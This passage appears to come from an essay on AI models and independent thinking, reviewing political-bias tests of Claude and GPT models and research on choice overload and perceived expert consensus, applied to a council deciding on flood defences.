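Anthropic and OpenAI have tested their own models for political bias. In November 2025, Anthropic gave several models pairs of political requests from opposite sides and had a Claude model judge whether they treated both sides alike. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 95% of pairs and GPT-5 in 89%. But Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 46% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. A model can be even-handed by giving each side an equally one-sided answer, which would leave both users with a narrow view. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political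 bias. But most questions people ask ChatGPT aren't political, so the rate for political questions could be much higher.

Results from outside tests are worse. The DeepTRACE audit found that GPT-5's research mode gave one-sided answers to more than half of the audit's debate questions, though some of those answers may have been fair. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues checked 16 models against more than 100 statements from their developers' published guidelines and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

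None of these tests measures people's independent thinking, because they examine only what the model writes. A better test would let people use a chatbot for several weeks, then give them a new problem without it and count the options they come up with. If the promise about independent thinking holds, they should come up with at least as many as people who had worked alone.

### Whether more views help

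One objection to gathering widely is that a councillor who struggles with five options may struggle more with thirty. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. Later studies often failed to find such an effect, and when Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect was close to zero. In 2015, Chernev and colleagues found that large selections do cause problems when the options are hard to compare and people don't know what they want. Both conditions apply to most councillors making their first decision about flood defences.

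Additional views can also make weak claims look stronger. In 2016 Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from each side. Where nearly all the economists agreed, the comments made participants think there was less agreement, even though they had seen the numbers. So if nine out of ten river studies find that dredging does nothing, a paragraph in favour of dredging may mislead the council even if it also sees that count.

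Both problems are worse at the end of the process than at the beginning. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the teams that used AI during the search collected about 20 ideas but submitted about three, and the large pool helped because they cut it down. A council can likewise search widely and then compare only a few plans closely. If an AI system does the cutting, it can list each rejected option with a short reason, such as "Dredging: the riverbed survey found it would not lower the water." Each reason takes a few seconds to read, and a resident who knows the survey is out of date can object.
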